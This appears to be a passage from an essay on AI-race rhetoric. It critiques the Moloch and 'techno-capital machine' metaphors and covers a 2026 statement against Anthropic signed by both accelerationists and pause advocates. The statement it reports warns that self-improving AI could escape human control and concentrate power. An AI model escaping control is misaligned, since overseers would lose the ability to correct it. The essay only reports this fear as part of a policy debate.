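Alexander chose a demon's name to emphasize how little the system resembles an agent, but by the end of his essay he describes Moloch as one that wants us dead, offers power in return for what we love, and might be killed by something on our side. Picturing a single enemy makes a single champion, the gardener, seem the natural answer. But the fourteen traps are separate, and a contract among the fish farmers would save the lake without changing Congress. Alexander's argument that no wall can keep competitors out doesn't depend on the name, but a reader who pictures a single monster may accept his conclusion without examining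 that argument.

Blaming Moloch can also excuse people too easily. Alexander writes that business practices are "set by Moloch, no one else has any choice in the matter", which is true only where competition is close to perfect. Saying that Moloch made Anthropic drop its pledge leaves nothing more to ask, but if the explanation is that the company expected its rivals not to pause, people can ask whether that expectation was reasonable and what else the company could have done.

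The metaphor of "the machine" has similar effects on the other side. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation with the founders of e/acc, one speaker described their opponents as wanting to destroy the techno-capital machine and "give the keys to a few hall monitors". Keys imply a driver, but the founders' own theory is that no one steers the economy. The image also leaves only two choices, to keep the machine running or to wreck it. In a real economy, coffee growers may poison their customers with a pesticide while bakers serve theirs well, and a law banning the pesticide would not affect the bakers.

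Critics also use loaded names. A reader commenting on *on the debate between jezos and leahy* quoted a phrase about entities "most inclined towards growth" and wrote that the word for such an entity is "cancer". But not all growth is like a tumor's, which kills its host. Children and forests grow too, and the comment doesn't address which kind of growth AI companies resemble.

Names matter even more if Verdon is right about what he calls hyperstition, a word from Land's circle for an idea that makes itself true. He thinks people who are obsessed with AI doom steer the world toward it. Mowshowitz similarly warns that expecting ruthless competition can bring it about. If they are right, calling Moloch unbeatable could discourage people from making the agreements needed to overcome it. "Accelerate or die" could do the same by persuading people that nobody will agree to slow down.

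### A statement that both camps signed

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Verdon, who wants to accelerate AI development, signed a public statement with people who want to stop it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

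The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement. Its signatories include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Connor Leahy, who had debated Verdon three years earlier, also signed, as did Émile Torres, the critic who described the two movements as an inch apart. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

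They do share a fear of one company gaining too much power. The statement criticizes Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase both can endorse for very different reasons. The center accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, so it objects that the rules would be too weak. Verdon told Hsu that arguments about AI doom tend to go along with regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, so he may fear rules that are too strong.

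The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is a stranger one for an accelerationist to endorse, since accelerationists oppose pledges to pause AI. Verdon could consistently object to the company using a reputation for safety to gain power, whatever he thinks of the pledge. The word "quietly" is also questionable, because Anthropic announced and explained the change.

The coalition would split over what to do next. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Verdon wants more companies and open-source projects to have equally powerful models. He told Hsu that Anthropic's recent trouble with the US government over its Mythos model would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had had models in the same class. PauseAI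 would consider three companies with such models worse than one.

Anthropic's defense rests on a prediction about competition. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety and careful ones succeed commercially. Alexander would expect developers to sacrifice safety whenever it put them at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can test the prediction by watching whether rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards and, if they don't, whether Anthropic keeps the ones that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's handling of the pledge to pause gave mixed evidence.

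Even a clear result wouldn't make people agree about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that what people think of the company depends on which parts they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. Their view of what would be sufficient is partly a forecast about how hard AI safety is. Anthropic looks good if a careful company can solve the problem, but being more careful than its rivals may not be enough if the problem is much harder than that.

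A joint demand for outside inspection might hold the coalition together longer than a joint condemnation. Verdon would have reason to want inspection because he most fears a company with a secret lead, and PauseAI would because nobody can enforce a halt without knowing what the companies are building. They would still have to agree on who appoints the inspectors, and Verdon would want proof that inspection wasn't a first step toward licensing.
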